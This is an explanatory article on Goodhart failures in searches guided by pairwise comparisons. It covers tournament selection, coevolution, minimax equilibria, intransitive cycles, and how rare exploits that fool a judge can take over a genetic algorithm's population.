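# Goodhart failures in searches guided by comparisons between candidates

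## What is a comparison function, and why use one to guide a search?

Many problems in engineering and computing, such as designing a wing, writing a program to play a game or answering a question with a language model, have more possible solutions than anyone could examine. A search is a procedure that examines some of these solutions, keeps the better ones and uses them to decide where to look next. Each solution it can examine is called a candidate. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on kinds of optimisation, describes the typical case, in which the procedure constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is and tries again, and only the final output matters.

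The true value of a candidate a, written V(a), is how well it serves the intended goal. A search can seldom measure V directly, so it relies on a proxy, which is some other measure used in place of V. The proxy can be a score for each candidate, such as a test result or a simulator's estimate. It can also be a comparison function, C(a, b), which takes two candidates and returns which is better, and sometimes by how much. The judge is whatever carries out the comparison. It can be a person, a program, a trained model, or a contest between the two candidates, such as a game of chess.

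One comparison gives little information when there are hundreds of candidates, so a search usually compares each candidate with several others. The pool is the set of candidates or opponents that a candidate faces at a given moment, and the candidate's win rate is the share of those comparisons that it wins. A high win rate often goes with a high true value. When it doesn't, a search that keeps the winners may produce candidates that win more often but serve the goal no better.

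### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a search that keeps a population of candidates, selects the better ones, and varies them to make the next generation. Suppose the goal is a paper plane that flies far in still air. Each candidate is a list of six numbers, the positions of the plane's six folds, and the search starts with 256 random lists.

In tournament selection, the algorithm draws two planes at random, somebody throws them side by side, and the one that lands farther becomes a parent. Both planes go back into the population, and the algorithm repeats the draw until it has 256 parents, with some planes appearing several times. In the variation step, the algorithm pairs the parents, builds new planes from the first three folds of one and the last three of the other (crossover), and shifts a few folds by a small random amount (mutation). The 256 new planes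 replace the old ones and the cycle starts again. Nobody has measured a distance, because the algorithm uses only which plane won each throw.

Selection pressure is how strongly the search favours candidates that the proxy prefers, and in tournament selection it depends on the size of the tournament. If the throws always pick out the better plane, the winner of a tournament of two comes from outside the best tenth of the planes only when both draws do, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best tenth therefore supplies 19% of the parents, compared with about 41% in a tournament of five. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, state the general rule that more competitors mean higher pressure. The effect compounds, so without variation, even tournaments of two would fill about 97% of the population with copies of the original best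 tenth after five generations.

### When the opponents evolve too

Coevolution keeps the usual loop of selecting and varying candidates, but it bases a candidate's fitness, the number that determines its chance of reproducing, on interactions with other candidates that are also evolving. For instance, a game-playing program might play against programs from a second population, whose own success depends on beating programs from the first.

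Richter (2018) explains in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* that in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, fitness depends only on the candidate itself, so two identical candidates have the same fitness whoever else is present. In coevolution, fitness also depends on which opponents the algorithm draws as evaluators, and those opponents change from one generation to the next. Coevolution researchers therefore distinguish objective fitness (V in the notation used here) from subjective fitness, which is commonly a win rate.

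Richter studies the difference in a number game, a model so simple that both quantities are easy to compute. In the simplest version each candidate is just a number and its objective fitness is that number. To evaluate a candidate x, the algorithm draws μ opponents from the other population and computes

win rate of x = (number of drawn opponents with a lower V than x) / μ.

A candidate x = 0.6 has a win rate of one half against the opponents 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Some generations later the opponents might be 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the same candidate's win rate would be zero, although V(x) is still 0.6 and the judge has made no mistake. If the opponents were all weaker than 0.6, its win rate would be one. Richter points out that subjective fitness approaches objective fitness if the sample is large and the opponents' values are spread evenly across the whole range. An actual run rarely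 meets those conditions. His own experiments used 12 evaluators from populations of 24, and he notes that coevolutionary runs can cycle or otherwise fail to make stable progress.

According to *Selection vs Control*, one feature of a typical selection process is that a candidate's quality does not depend on earlier choices. The essay considers a search whose objective depends on its own choices, but sets it aside as an oddity of decision theory. In coevolution this dependence is routine, at least for subjective fitness, because the survivors of the previous generation serve as the test for the current one.

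### Why compare at all?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the case for comparisons in a short note, *Optimizing with comparisons*. He imagines a user who must approve or disapprove of actions that an AI system proposes. The user could give each action a rating V(a) between 0 and 1, but Christiano finds such ratings hard to give, because his sense of how good an action is depends on what the system is capable of and what the alternatives were. Choosing between two actions feels much easier to him.

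In his formal setting, C(a, b) lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the first candidate is better and negative when the second is, and a larger magnitude means a larger difference. He assumes that C(a, b) = −C(b, a), so swapping the candidates only flips the sign. Real judges may violate this. For example, a judge who always favours the first candidate would give +1 in both orders. Asking in both orders and taking (C(a, b) − C(b, a))/2 corrects for this, giving zero, a tie, in this example. A judge can also use only +1 and −1, or add 0 for ties.

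Existing scores V can be turned into a comparison function by setting C(a, b) = V(a) − V(b). Most search methods need only comparisons, either to test a small change against the current version or to choose among several versions. For evolutionary search, Christiano suggests defining the fitness of x as the average of C(x, y) over candidates y from the current population. If every comparison gives +1 or −1, this average is twice the win rate minus one. Here too, the pool of candidates used for comparison changes during the search, even with a single population. It is less obvious where such a search ends up when the comparisons form a cycle, and Christiano uses game theory to answer this.

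He also argues that useful scores would have to be sensitive to small improvements, because a search can't select for improvements that leave the score unchanged. But if slight differences in score are to count, the rater must be extremely consistent over time. If one answer gets 0.71 on Monday and another gets 0.70 on Friday, the difference may come only from the rater's mood. Comparing the two answers directly removes that source of noise.

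Christiano argues from introspection, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports measurements from seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to compare items or to give each one a number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had put higher, and counted errors in both groups.

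| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
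| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster than scoring in all seven tasks and had the lower error in six. The last two rows deserve less weight because taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" there means only how often workers disagreed with each other. The results still show that comparisons can beat scores, even though scores can always be turned into comparisons afterwards. This is possible because people apparently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Comparisons also avoid the problem that some raters are generous and others severe.

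A comparison gives less detail than a score from 0 to 100 because it has only two possible outcomes. But when the researchers pooled five workers' answers to estimate the actual quantities, comparisons did about as well as scores on spelling and better on distances and pitch. Comparisons were also better in all three tasks at putting the items in the right order, which is mostly what a search needs.

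Ratings can still be useful, however. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to pick the best few items from a large pool on a small budget, and they treat ratings as potentially cheaper and easier than comparisons. This conflicts less with the earlier timings than it seems to, because their ratings are a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while the Mechanical Turk workers had to produce numbers. A few of these ratings give a rough idea of which items are good. Comparisons are better at separating close contenders, but their usefulness depends heavily on which items are paired, since learning which of the two worst items is worse does almost nothing to find the best. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of items, so 256 paper planes make 32,640 pairs. Goldberger and Rudi avoid some of these comparisons by inference.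 If A beats B, C beats D, and B then beats C, their model also raises its estimate of A over D, a pair that nobody compared. This inference assumes that each item has one underlying quality, which can be false.

Another reason to use comparisons is that they keep selection pressure steady when the scale of the scores changes. An older scheme, proportionate selection, gives each candidate a chance of reproducing in proportion to its score. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the first reproduces twice as often. Add 100 to both scores, and the advantage shrinks to about 1%, though neither candidate has changed. A tournament uses only the order of the scores, so such changes don't affect it. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculate how long the best candidate takes to fill all but one place in the population when selection acts alone.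 For 256 candidates with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula for proportionate selection gives about 1,400 generations. Squaring every score halves that time without changing the order. Tournaments of two need ten or eleven generations in either case. This steady pressure is useful when the order is right, but a tournament favors the higher-ranked candidate just as strongly when the order is wrong.

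Finally, there is often no score to use. Nobody has a formula for how well a program plays checkers, but any two programs can play a game. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter, defines coevolutionary algorithms as tackling problems for which no function for evaluating candidates is present or known. These algorithms combine the outcomes of interactions instead. The drawback, according to the chapter, is that it is hard to judge whether an algorithm is progressing without an explicit measure. Developers of language models often rely on comparisons too, asking people or other models which of two answers is better.

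### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Goodhart's law now refers more generally to the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, begin with someone who cannot observe the goal and so keeps every option whose proxy value exceeds some threshold. A higher threshold means more selection pressure. They mention evolutionary selection as another form of this pressure, and they distinguish four ways in which the link between proxy and goal can fail.

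In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. The paper plane with the longest single throw out of 256 is probably a good plane, but it probably also caught a helpful draught, so its next throw will tend to be shorter. In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its range, so its highest readings are a poor guide to wind damage.

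The causal variant requires someone to intervene on the proxy, or on something that connects it to the goal, in a way that breaks the link between them. For example, a teacher can raise grades by changing them in the register, but the students learn nothing from this. The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to kill them and collect the reward, and the number of cobras increased.

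*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four variants, denies that the regressional variant is Goodhart's law at all. It also describes cases that the list does not bring out, many of them between someone who delegates a task and someone who carries it out. Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition gives the first objection some support, because it requires the relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, candidates with higher proxy scores still have higher true values on average, so it is still right to choose the candidate with the highest score, even though the proxy overstates its value.

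### Three ways a comparison can depart from the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant treat the proxy as a number assigned to each option. A comparison function is equivalent to such a number if and only if it is transitive, meaning that whenever a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c.

A transitive comparison is equivalent to a ranking if there are finitely many candidates, no ties, and a judge who always gives the same verdict on the same pair. We can score each candidate by the number of others it beats. If a beats b, then by transitivity a also beats everything that b beats, so a has the higher score. The scores therefore reproduce every verdict, and sorting by them gives the ranking. Conversely, any list of distinct scores gives a transitive comparison.

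A transitive comparison may still produce the wrong ranking. Suppose that three reports answer the same question. The shortest is accurate, the middle one is partly right, the longest is mostly wrong, and the judge always prefers the longer report. Its verdicts are transitive, but they rank the reports in exactly the reverse order of their true value. Consistency is weak evidence of quality. Ten candidates allow 3,628,800 rankings, all of them transitive, and if no two candidates are equally good, only one ranking matches the order of V. A judge that prefers the wrong thing is the simplest source of failure. Since the comparison is equivalent to a score, it can fail in all the ways that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

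A comparison can also be intransitive, so that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. This can happen even with a careful judge. Suppose a buyer compares bicycles on speed, comfort and price, and prefers whichever bicycle is better on two of the three. The order from best to worst is a, b, c on speed; b, c, a on comfort; and c, a, b on price. Then a beats b on speed and price, b beats c on speed and comfort, and c beats a on comfort and price. No score can represent these verdicts, since a would need a higher score than b, b than c, and c than a. The inference in Goldberger and Rudi's model would also go wrong here, because it would place a above c based on the first two verdicts, but the buyer prefers c.

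The true value V is a single number for each candidate, so ranking candidates by V can't produce a cycle. At least one of the buyer's three verdicts must therefore either contradict V or pick a winner between two equally good bicycles. We can't tell which one from the verdicts alone.

The remaining source of failure is the pool. C(a, b) takes only two candidates, so the pool cannot affect any individual verdict, but it does affect the win rate that the search computes from many verdicts. In the number game, if all candidates face the same opponents, the pool changes their win rates but never puts a worse candidate above a better one. Richter's algorithm draws a separate sample of opponents for each candidate, so a worse candidate can finish above a better one by drawing easier opponents.

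When the games involve chance, the order can reverse even if all programs meet the same opponents. Suppose program a always beats beginners and always loses to experts, while program b beats beginners 80% of the time, experts 40% of the time, and usually beats a. There is no circle here, because experts usually beat b, b usually beats a, and a beats beginners. Yet in a pool of nine beginners and one expert, a wins 90% of its games and b only 76%, so the search keeps a. With nine experts and one beginner, the figures are 10% and 44%, so the search keeps b. If the goal is a program that does well against experts, the search keeps the wrong one when it uses the first pool, even though every game had a fair result.

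## What does a search by comparisons converge to?

If comparisons are transitive and their outcomes are certain, the search moves up a fixed ranking, regardless of how common each candidate is in the pool. Tournament selection increases the share of the top candidate until it fills the population, and the search then improves only if variation produces a higher-ranked candidate. The pool's composition also doesn't affect the ranking when C(a, b) = V(a) − V(b), where V is true value. The average comparison of x with the pool is then V(x) minus the pool's mean true value, so every candidate's score is shifted by the same amount.

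The search progresses less directly when verdicts are uncertain. In the earlier example with beginners and experts, program a overtakes the better program b as long as beginners are common. But experts beat a and b more often than not, and presumably beginners too, so the experts' share rises in every generation, regardless of which of the others is leading. If one candidate beats each of the others more than half the time, the search converges to it, even if the others beat one another in a cycle. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine preferences, call such a candidate a Condorcet winner, after an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

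However, what the search converges to depends on the judge. With the judge that always prefers the longer report, the search converges quickly and reliably on the report that is mostly wrong.

### The minimax equilibrium

Without a Condorcet winner, it is less clear what the search converges to. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano addresses this by treating C as the payoff of a zero-sum game in which two players each choose a candidate. If they choose a and b, the first player receives C(a, b) and the second receives −C(a, b). Players may also choose at random, and their probabilities then play the same role as candidates' shares of a pool.

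A minimax equilibrium is a mixture that no single candidate beats on average. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it the minimax winner and trace the idea to social choice theory in the 1960s. Unlike a Condorcet winner, it always exists. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) notes that almost all zero-sum games have exactly one equilibrium, so the minimax winner is also nearly always unique.

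Christiano's fitness rule for an evolutionary search scores each candidate x by E[C(x, y)], its average comparison with the current population. He claims that if the search converges, it reaches the minimax equilibrium. To see why, suppose that the candidates' shares of the population stop changing.

1. Every candidate that keeps a positive share must have the same fitness. Otherwise the fitter ones would still be gaining on the others.
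2. That common fitness is zero. Since C(a, b) = −C(b, a), each pairing within the pool cancels its mirror image, and the pool as a whole ties with itself.
3. A candidate whose share has shrunk to nothing cannot have positive fitness against the final pool. If it did, its share would have been growing as the pool approached that state.

So no candidate has a positive average against the final pool, which is the definition of the equilibrium. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) lists a more general version of this result as part of the "folk theorem" of evolutionary game theory. That version requires every type to be present at the start. The condition matters for a search because a population made up entirely of one candidate gives selection no other candidates to act on. Without mutation, that population will never change, even if an untried candidate would beat it every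 time.

### Three candidates in a circle

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have true values of 1, 2 and 3. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and a match between two copies of the same candidate counts as half a win. Of these three results, only C usually beating A agrees with the true values.

In a pool of one A, eight Bs and one C, the win rate of A is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.78. The table gives the other win rates and the mean true value of each pool.

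| Pool | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A, 8 B, 1 C | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 8 A, 1 B, 1 C | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 1 A, 1 B, 8 C | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| One third each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

In the first pool, the worst candidate, A, leads and the best, C, comes last, because most opponents are Bs, which lose to A but beat C. C leads when As are common, and B leads when Cs are common. Only the equal mixture gives no candidate an advantage, so it is the minimax equilibrium. Its mean true value is 2, whereas a population of only Cs would have a mean of 3.

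A knockout has a similar problem. If A and B play first, A probably wins and then probably loses to C. If B and C play first, A is the likely champion. Whichever candidate sits out the first match wins the knockout with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so whoever draws up the schedule largely decides the result. The champion's expected true value is 2.73 if C sits out and 1.27 if A does.

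### Whether the search gets there

Christiano's condition, "if they converge", is easy to read past, but the search often fails to meet it. The standard model of selection is replicator dynamics, in which the share of each type grows in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the average of the whole pool. Here the pool's average is always zero. Write p_A, p_B and p_C for the three shares, and score a comparison as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 0.8 for the winner of each pair. The growth rates are then

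- growth rate of p_A = 0.8 × (p_B − p_C)
- growth rate of p_B = 0.8 × (p_C − p_A)
- growth rate of p_C = 0.8 × (p_A − p_B).

These rates add up to zero, so the product p_A × p_B × p_C never changes. The product is 1/27, or about 0.037, at the equilibrium, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008 in the pool with eight Bs. A search that starts from that pool can therefore never reach the equilibrium. It circles through the pool with 80% A, then the one with 80% C, and then back to the original one. Although every step follows the comparisons, the mean true value falls from 2.0 to 1.3, rises to 2.7 and returns to 2.0 over a full circuit.

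Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the orbits are closed in any zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors. With more candidates, the path can be more complicated. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that if some equilibrium includes all the candidates, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. In games without such an equilibrium, selection still eliminates any candidate that is in no equilibrium. For example, a fourth candidate that loses to A, B and C would die out, but the other three would keep circling.

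Replicator dynamics assume that shares change continuously, but a genetic algorithm changes them one generation at a time. In a large population, tournaments of two multiply each share by twice the candidate's win rate. The three win rates in the example always add to 1.5, so the multipliers average 1. Positive numbers that average 1 have a product below 1 unless they are all equal. The product of the shares therefore falls every generation, and the population spirals away from the equilibrium.

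If the pool starts with 10% A, 80% B and 10% C, the shares after one generation are 15.6%, 80% and 4.4%. After six generations they are about 89%, 9% and 2%, and the mean true value has dropped from 2.0 to 1.13. In a population of 256, C is down to about three copies in the fourth generation. If chance eliminates C then, only A and B remain, and A, the worst candidate, takes over. If C survives, B falls below one expected copy by the ninth generation. Once B is gone, C, the best candidate, takes over because it beats A. The same judge and starting pool can therefore lead to either the worst or the best candidate, depending on whether C or B is eliminated first.

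This outward drift also occurs outside tournaments of two. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) studies multiplicative weights, a common learning rule that multiplies each option's share by an exponential function of that option's payoff. In almost all zero-sum games, play under this rule does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium, even when the equilibrium gives every option a positive share.

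Other update rules do better, such as best-response dynamics, which moves the pool towards whichever candidate currently does best against it. According to *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2019), this rule leads to the equilibrium in zero-sum Rock-Paper-Scissors if time is continuous. In discrete steps, it settles into periodic orbits around the equilibrium, which shrink towards it as the steps get smaller. Whether a search converges therefore depends on its update rule as well as its comparison function.

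### Averages over time

A search that circles may still have a useful average. Over a full circuit of the continuous dynamics, A's share returns to where it began, so its growth rate averages zero, which requires p_B and p_C to have the same average. The same argument applies to B and C, so each candidate's share averages one third.

*On incremental deployability* (2018) shows that the average can converge to the equilibrium even when the population moves away from it. When Hedge, a version of multiplicative weights, is run on rock-paper-scissors, the current strategy moves away from the equilibrium, but the average of all the strategies used so far converges to it. Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result, which they use to train a system on comparisons between its own outputs. They show that the average pool approaches the minimax equilibrium if regret divided by the number of rounds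 goes to zero. Regret is the amount by which the best single candidate, chosen in hindsight, would have outscored the pools that the search actually used.

A pool always ties with itself, so its total score over T rounds is zero. Regret is therefore the highest total that any one candidate would have scored against all the past pools. Dividing that total by T gives the candidate's average score against the average pool. So if regret per round is small, no candidate can beat the average pool by much.

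This guarantee usually requires smaller steps as the run gets longer, while tournaments of two always take the same large step. *Stable and Historic Behavior in Replicator Equations Generated by Similar-Order Preserving Mappings* (Saburov, 2022) studies discrete versions of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff for a win depends on the current shares, and the averages also fail to converge. The population lingers near one corner, where a single type makes up almost the whole population, then moves quickly to the next corner and stays there longer. Each stay is so much longer than the previous ones that it pulls the average toward that corner. Averaging the averages doesn't produce convergence either, however many times it is repeated.

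An average pool also has limited use if the goal is a single design. A user who needs a wing must build A, B or C, and one picked at random from the equilibrium has a one-in-three chance of being the worst. Mixtures make more sense for strategies in a repeated game, where being unpredictable is valuable.

### What a win rate leaves out

A program can win most of its comparisons and still score fewer points in total. Suppose two programs attempt ten tasks, and the goal is the highest total score. The first program is ahead by 1 point on six tasks and behind by 10 points on the other four, so it wins 60% of the comparisons but loses by 34 points in total. A search that counts wins will keep the first program and may well lower the total further, since a variation that narrowly wins a seventh task but loses another 50 points would look like an improvement.

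Christiano thinks the equilibrium is "perfectly fine" for most of the uses he has in mind, even if C returns only +1 or −1, discarding the margins. Whether it is fine depends on what the margins mean. In the ten-task example they are part of the goal, so discarding them reverses the result. But if some tasks award points on a much larger scale for no good reason, those tasks dominate the raw totals, and counting wins may be the better choice. Margins reported by human judges can be similarly hard to compare, because one judge may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better".

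### Rival definitions of the best candidate

A Condorcet winner has an obvious claim to be the best candidate according to the judge, but it may not have the highest average win rate. Suppose that X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, and Y beats Z 95% of the time. X is the Condorcet winner, with an average win rate of 55%. Y usually loses to X but averages 70%, because it beats Z so often. The candidate with the highest average win rate, in this case Y, is called the Borda winner.

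If the search starts with equal numbers of X, Y and Z, selection favours Y at first. As Z dies out, Y gets fewer easy wins and selection shifts to X. A short search may therefore return Y, the Borda winner, and a longer one X, the Condorcet winner. The minimax equilibrium here is X alone, which matches the result of the longer search. Which winner is better for the user depends on whether doing well against Z matters.

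The Borda winner also depends on which candidates are in the pool, because each candidate's score is an average over them. When the pool grows from three candidates to ten, eight of them copies of B, A moves from a tie to first place, as the table above shows. The minimax equilibrium is robust to copies because the extra Bs only split B's third among themselves. This is an advantage in a search, where successful candidates leave many near-identical descendants.

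In coevolution research, a solution concept is a rule that specifies which candidates, or sets of candidates, count as solutions, given the outcomes of all interactions. Under one concept, a solution must do at least as well as every other candidate against every opponent. No candidate in the A, B, C example qualifies, because A does best against B, B against C, and C against A. Under another, the solution is the candidate with the highest average result over all opponents. This is Borda's rule if each opponent counts equally. A third concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, it coincides with the minimax equilibrium.

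The choice of solution concept affects whether "the best solution so far" means anything. In *Monotonic Solution Concepts in Coevolution* (2005), Sevan Ficici imagines a coevolutionary algorithm that periodically reports the best solution it has found, and asks whether the quality of the reported solutions can only go up. The Nash equilibrium guarantees this, but the solution concept that the conventional algorithm implements does not. In the table's example, a search that reports whichever candidate has the highest win rate in the current pool will report A, then C, then B, and then A again.

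A search that aims for an equilibrium can find one and then lose it, as Benford and Lehre note of coevolutionary algorithms in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2025). Without a score for individual candidates, identifying the best one so far in order to set it aside takes a lot of computation and is somewhat subjective. They derive conditions under which an algorithm reliably retains a strict equilibrium, in which a player who changes strategy alone does worse. When two players choose from the same candidates and C is antisymmetric, a strict equilibrium means that both choose a Condorcet winner, so the conditions don't help with a cycle like A, B and C.

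### Is the equilibrium good enough?

Christiano calls the minimax equilibrium "the only possibly-sensible solution" if we have only the comparisons to go on, though he adds that it need not be sensible. He is still fairly content with it, because nothing reliably outperforms the candidates in it. For any x in the equilibrium and any alternative y, there is some plausible z against which x does better than y. Ties aside, this follows from the definition of the equilibrium, since a y that did better than x against every candidate in the mixture would beat the mixture on average.

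In the example, A passes this test because it does better than C against B, even though C has three times A's true value and beats A nine times out of ten. The guarantee concerns how candidates compare and does not involve their true value, V. It also holds for the longest report in the transitive example, which nothing beats and which is mostly wrong.

In the example, two of the three verdicts are wrong and most are lopsided, but a much better judge can still give the worst candidate almost half of the equilibrium mixture. For instance, three candidates P, Q and R might have true values of 3, 2 and 1. The judge correctly prefers P to Q and Q to R 90% of the time, and its only mistake is a slight one, preferring R to P 55% of the time. In a three-way cycle, each candidate's equilibrium share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.8 between Q and R, 0.1 between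 R and P, and 0.8 between P and Q, so the equilibrium is about 47% P, 6% Q and 47% R.

Borda's rule handles this case better. Against the other two candidates, P averages 67.5%, Q 50% and R 32.5%, which is the correct order. This result assumes an even pool, but selection soon makes the pool uneven.

Swamy and colleagues defend the minimax winner for a different situation, in which raters disagree with each other and their combined preferences can form a cycle even if each rater is consistent. Choosing any one option may then leave a large group permanently dissatisfied, whereas a mixture gives every group something. This is a good argument when no single V exists and the disagreement deserves respect. It is much weaker when V exists and the cycle comes from errors, because mixing a right answer with a wrong one isn't fair to anybody. The comparisons look the same in both situations, so someone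 has to use other evidence to decide which one applies.

### What is the proxy?

In a comment to Manheim, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski suggested that all the variants of Goodhart's law require a system that is clearly optimising a proxy. He therefore tentatively limited the law to selection processes, with a possible exception for the causal variant, and left out controllers such as thermostats, whose goals we can often only guess. He soon backed away from this limit but still thought the idea was clearer for selection, where the search can access the proxy but not the true value.

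A search by comparisons is a selection process, but its proxy is hard to identify. C is probably not the proxy, because it takes two candidates, while a proxy in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense assigns a number to each one. The minimax equilibrium doesn't work either, because a search that circles it forever gets no closer to it. No fixed measure of the population can rise throughout the circuit, because it must return to its starting value when the population returns to its starting point.

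The remaining proxy is the win rate against the current pool. Selection acts on the number it gives each candidate, so Demski's condition holds within one generation. In the pool with eight Bs, the win rate ranks the three candidates in the reverse order of their true values, so selecting harder on it produces more copies of A, the candidate with the lowest true value. The proxy changes between generations as the pool changes. With the three candidates weighted equally, the correlation between win rate and true value is −1 when Bs dominate the pool, but +0.5 when As or Cs do.

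This resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant, in which the candidates move to an unfamiliar region while the proxy stays the same. In the circle of A, B and C, however, selection changes the proxy itself, because the win rate depends on how common each of the three candidates is in the pool. Someone who checked the win rate against the true values while As were common would have found it a reasonable proxy, but the search would later have made it a bad one, even with the same judge.

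## Why can a genetic algorithm get worse by selecting harder on a flawed comparison?

If a judge is transitive and always gives the same verdict on the same pair, the search moves up a fixed ranking, whatever candidates are in the pool. The ranking itself can still be wrong. A flawed ranking often only slows the search. Whether it does more harm depends on which candidates the judge puts at the very top, because harder selection takes more of the parents from there.

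### A judge with an irrelevant preference

Suppose every candidate has a true value V and an irrelevant feature S, such as the elegance of a written report's typeface. V and S are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge prefers the candidate with the higher V + S. The judge picks the better candidate in 75% of random pairs. It errs only when the worse candidate has the higher S, which happens in half of all pairs, and the gap in S is larger than the gap in V, which happens in half of those.

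Suppose the judge now picks the candidate with the highest V + S out of n. If m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normals, the winner's sum averages √2 × m(n), because V + S has a standard deviation of √2. V and S contribute equally to the sum, so the winner's expected true value V is half of this, or m(n)/√2.

With 5 candidates that comes to 0.82, with 20 to 1.32 and with 100 to 1.77. A perfect judge would get m(n), or 1.16, 1.87 and 2.51. The flawed judge needs about 13 candidates to do as well as a perfect judge with 5, and roughly 150 to match a perfect judge with 20. More selection still always helps here, in line with the earlier point about errors that follow a bell curve. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanations about AI alignment, credits that point to Garrabrant.

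### One exploit in a hundred

Now suppose that 1% of the candidates are exploits and the rest of the setup is unchanged. The exploits have a true value of −5, but a flaw in the judge makes them beat every ordinary candidate. The judge is still transitive, because the exploits only add a new group at the top of its ranking.

The chance that n candidates include no exploit is 0.99ⁿ. If there is none, the winner's expected true value is m(n)/√2 as before, and otherwise it is −5. So

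expected true value = 0.99ⁿ × m(n)/√2 − 5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| Candidates compared | Expected V, no exploits | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected V, 1% exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 5% | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 7% | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 18% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | −2.52 |

The winner's expected true value rises at first as the number of candidates grows, because the judge sorts ordinary candidates reasonably well. It peaks at seven candidates, and with 26 or more, the winner is worse on average than a candidate picked at random.

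Testing the judge on random pairs would hardly reveal the problem. Only about 2% of pairs contain an exploit, so the flaw lowers the judge's accuracy from 75% to 73.5%. Yet selecting as hard as you like is safe only with the judge that lacks the flaw.

### From a rare variant to the whole population

A genetic algorithm can get worse by selecting on a flawed comparison even when its tournaments are small, because selection compounds over generations. The winner of a match between two winners is the best of four, and the next round gives the best of eight. In a large population with a transitive judge and no mutation or crossover, t generations of tournaments of two therefore have the same effect as a single tournament among 2ᵗ of the original candidates.

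When exploits make up 1% of the starting population, the mean true value over the first seven generations is 0.29, 0.50, 0.54, 0.32, −0.31, −1.50 and −3.11. The exploits' share roughly doubles each generation while they are rare, reaches 47% in the sixth generation and passes 99% in the ninth. With tournaments of five, the mean reaches 0.54 in the first generation, then falls to slightly below zero in the second and about −3 in the third.

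Variation can introduce exploits even if the initial population has none. Suppose one new candidate in 10,000 is an exploit. A population of 256 produces 25,600 new candidates in 100 generations, so there is about a 92% chance of at least one exploit. A single exploit can still disappear by chance. Filling 256 tournaments of two takes 512 draws, and the exploit has about a one in seven chance of never being drawn. If it survives the first few generations, it will probably take over the population.

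Variation can also break an exploit, since a trick that depends on several exact settings may not survive crossover. If a fraction u of an exploit's offspring lose the trick, then in tournaments of size k the number of exploits grows by a factor of about k(1 − u) per generation while they are rare. For an exploit to spread, more than half of its offspring must keep the trick when k = 2, but just over a fifth is enough when k = 5. Harder selection therefore spreads exploits faster, including fragile ones that would die out under gentler selection.

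Inheritance also explains why a consistent fault in the judge is worse than a random one. If a tired judge picks the wrong plane by accident, its undeserved offspring have no special advantage in the next round. But if the judge always favors glossy paper, the offspring of a glossy plane inherit the gloss, so the judge favors them too.

### How the tail of the error matters

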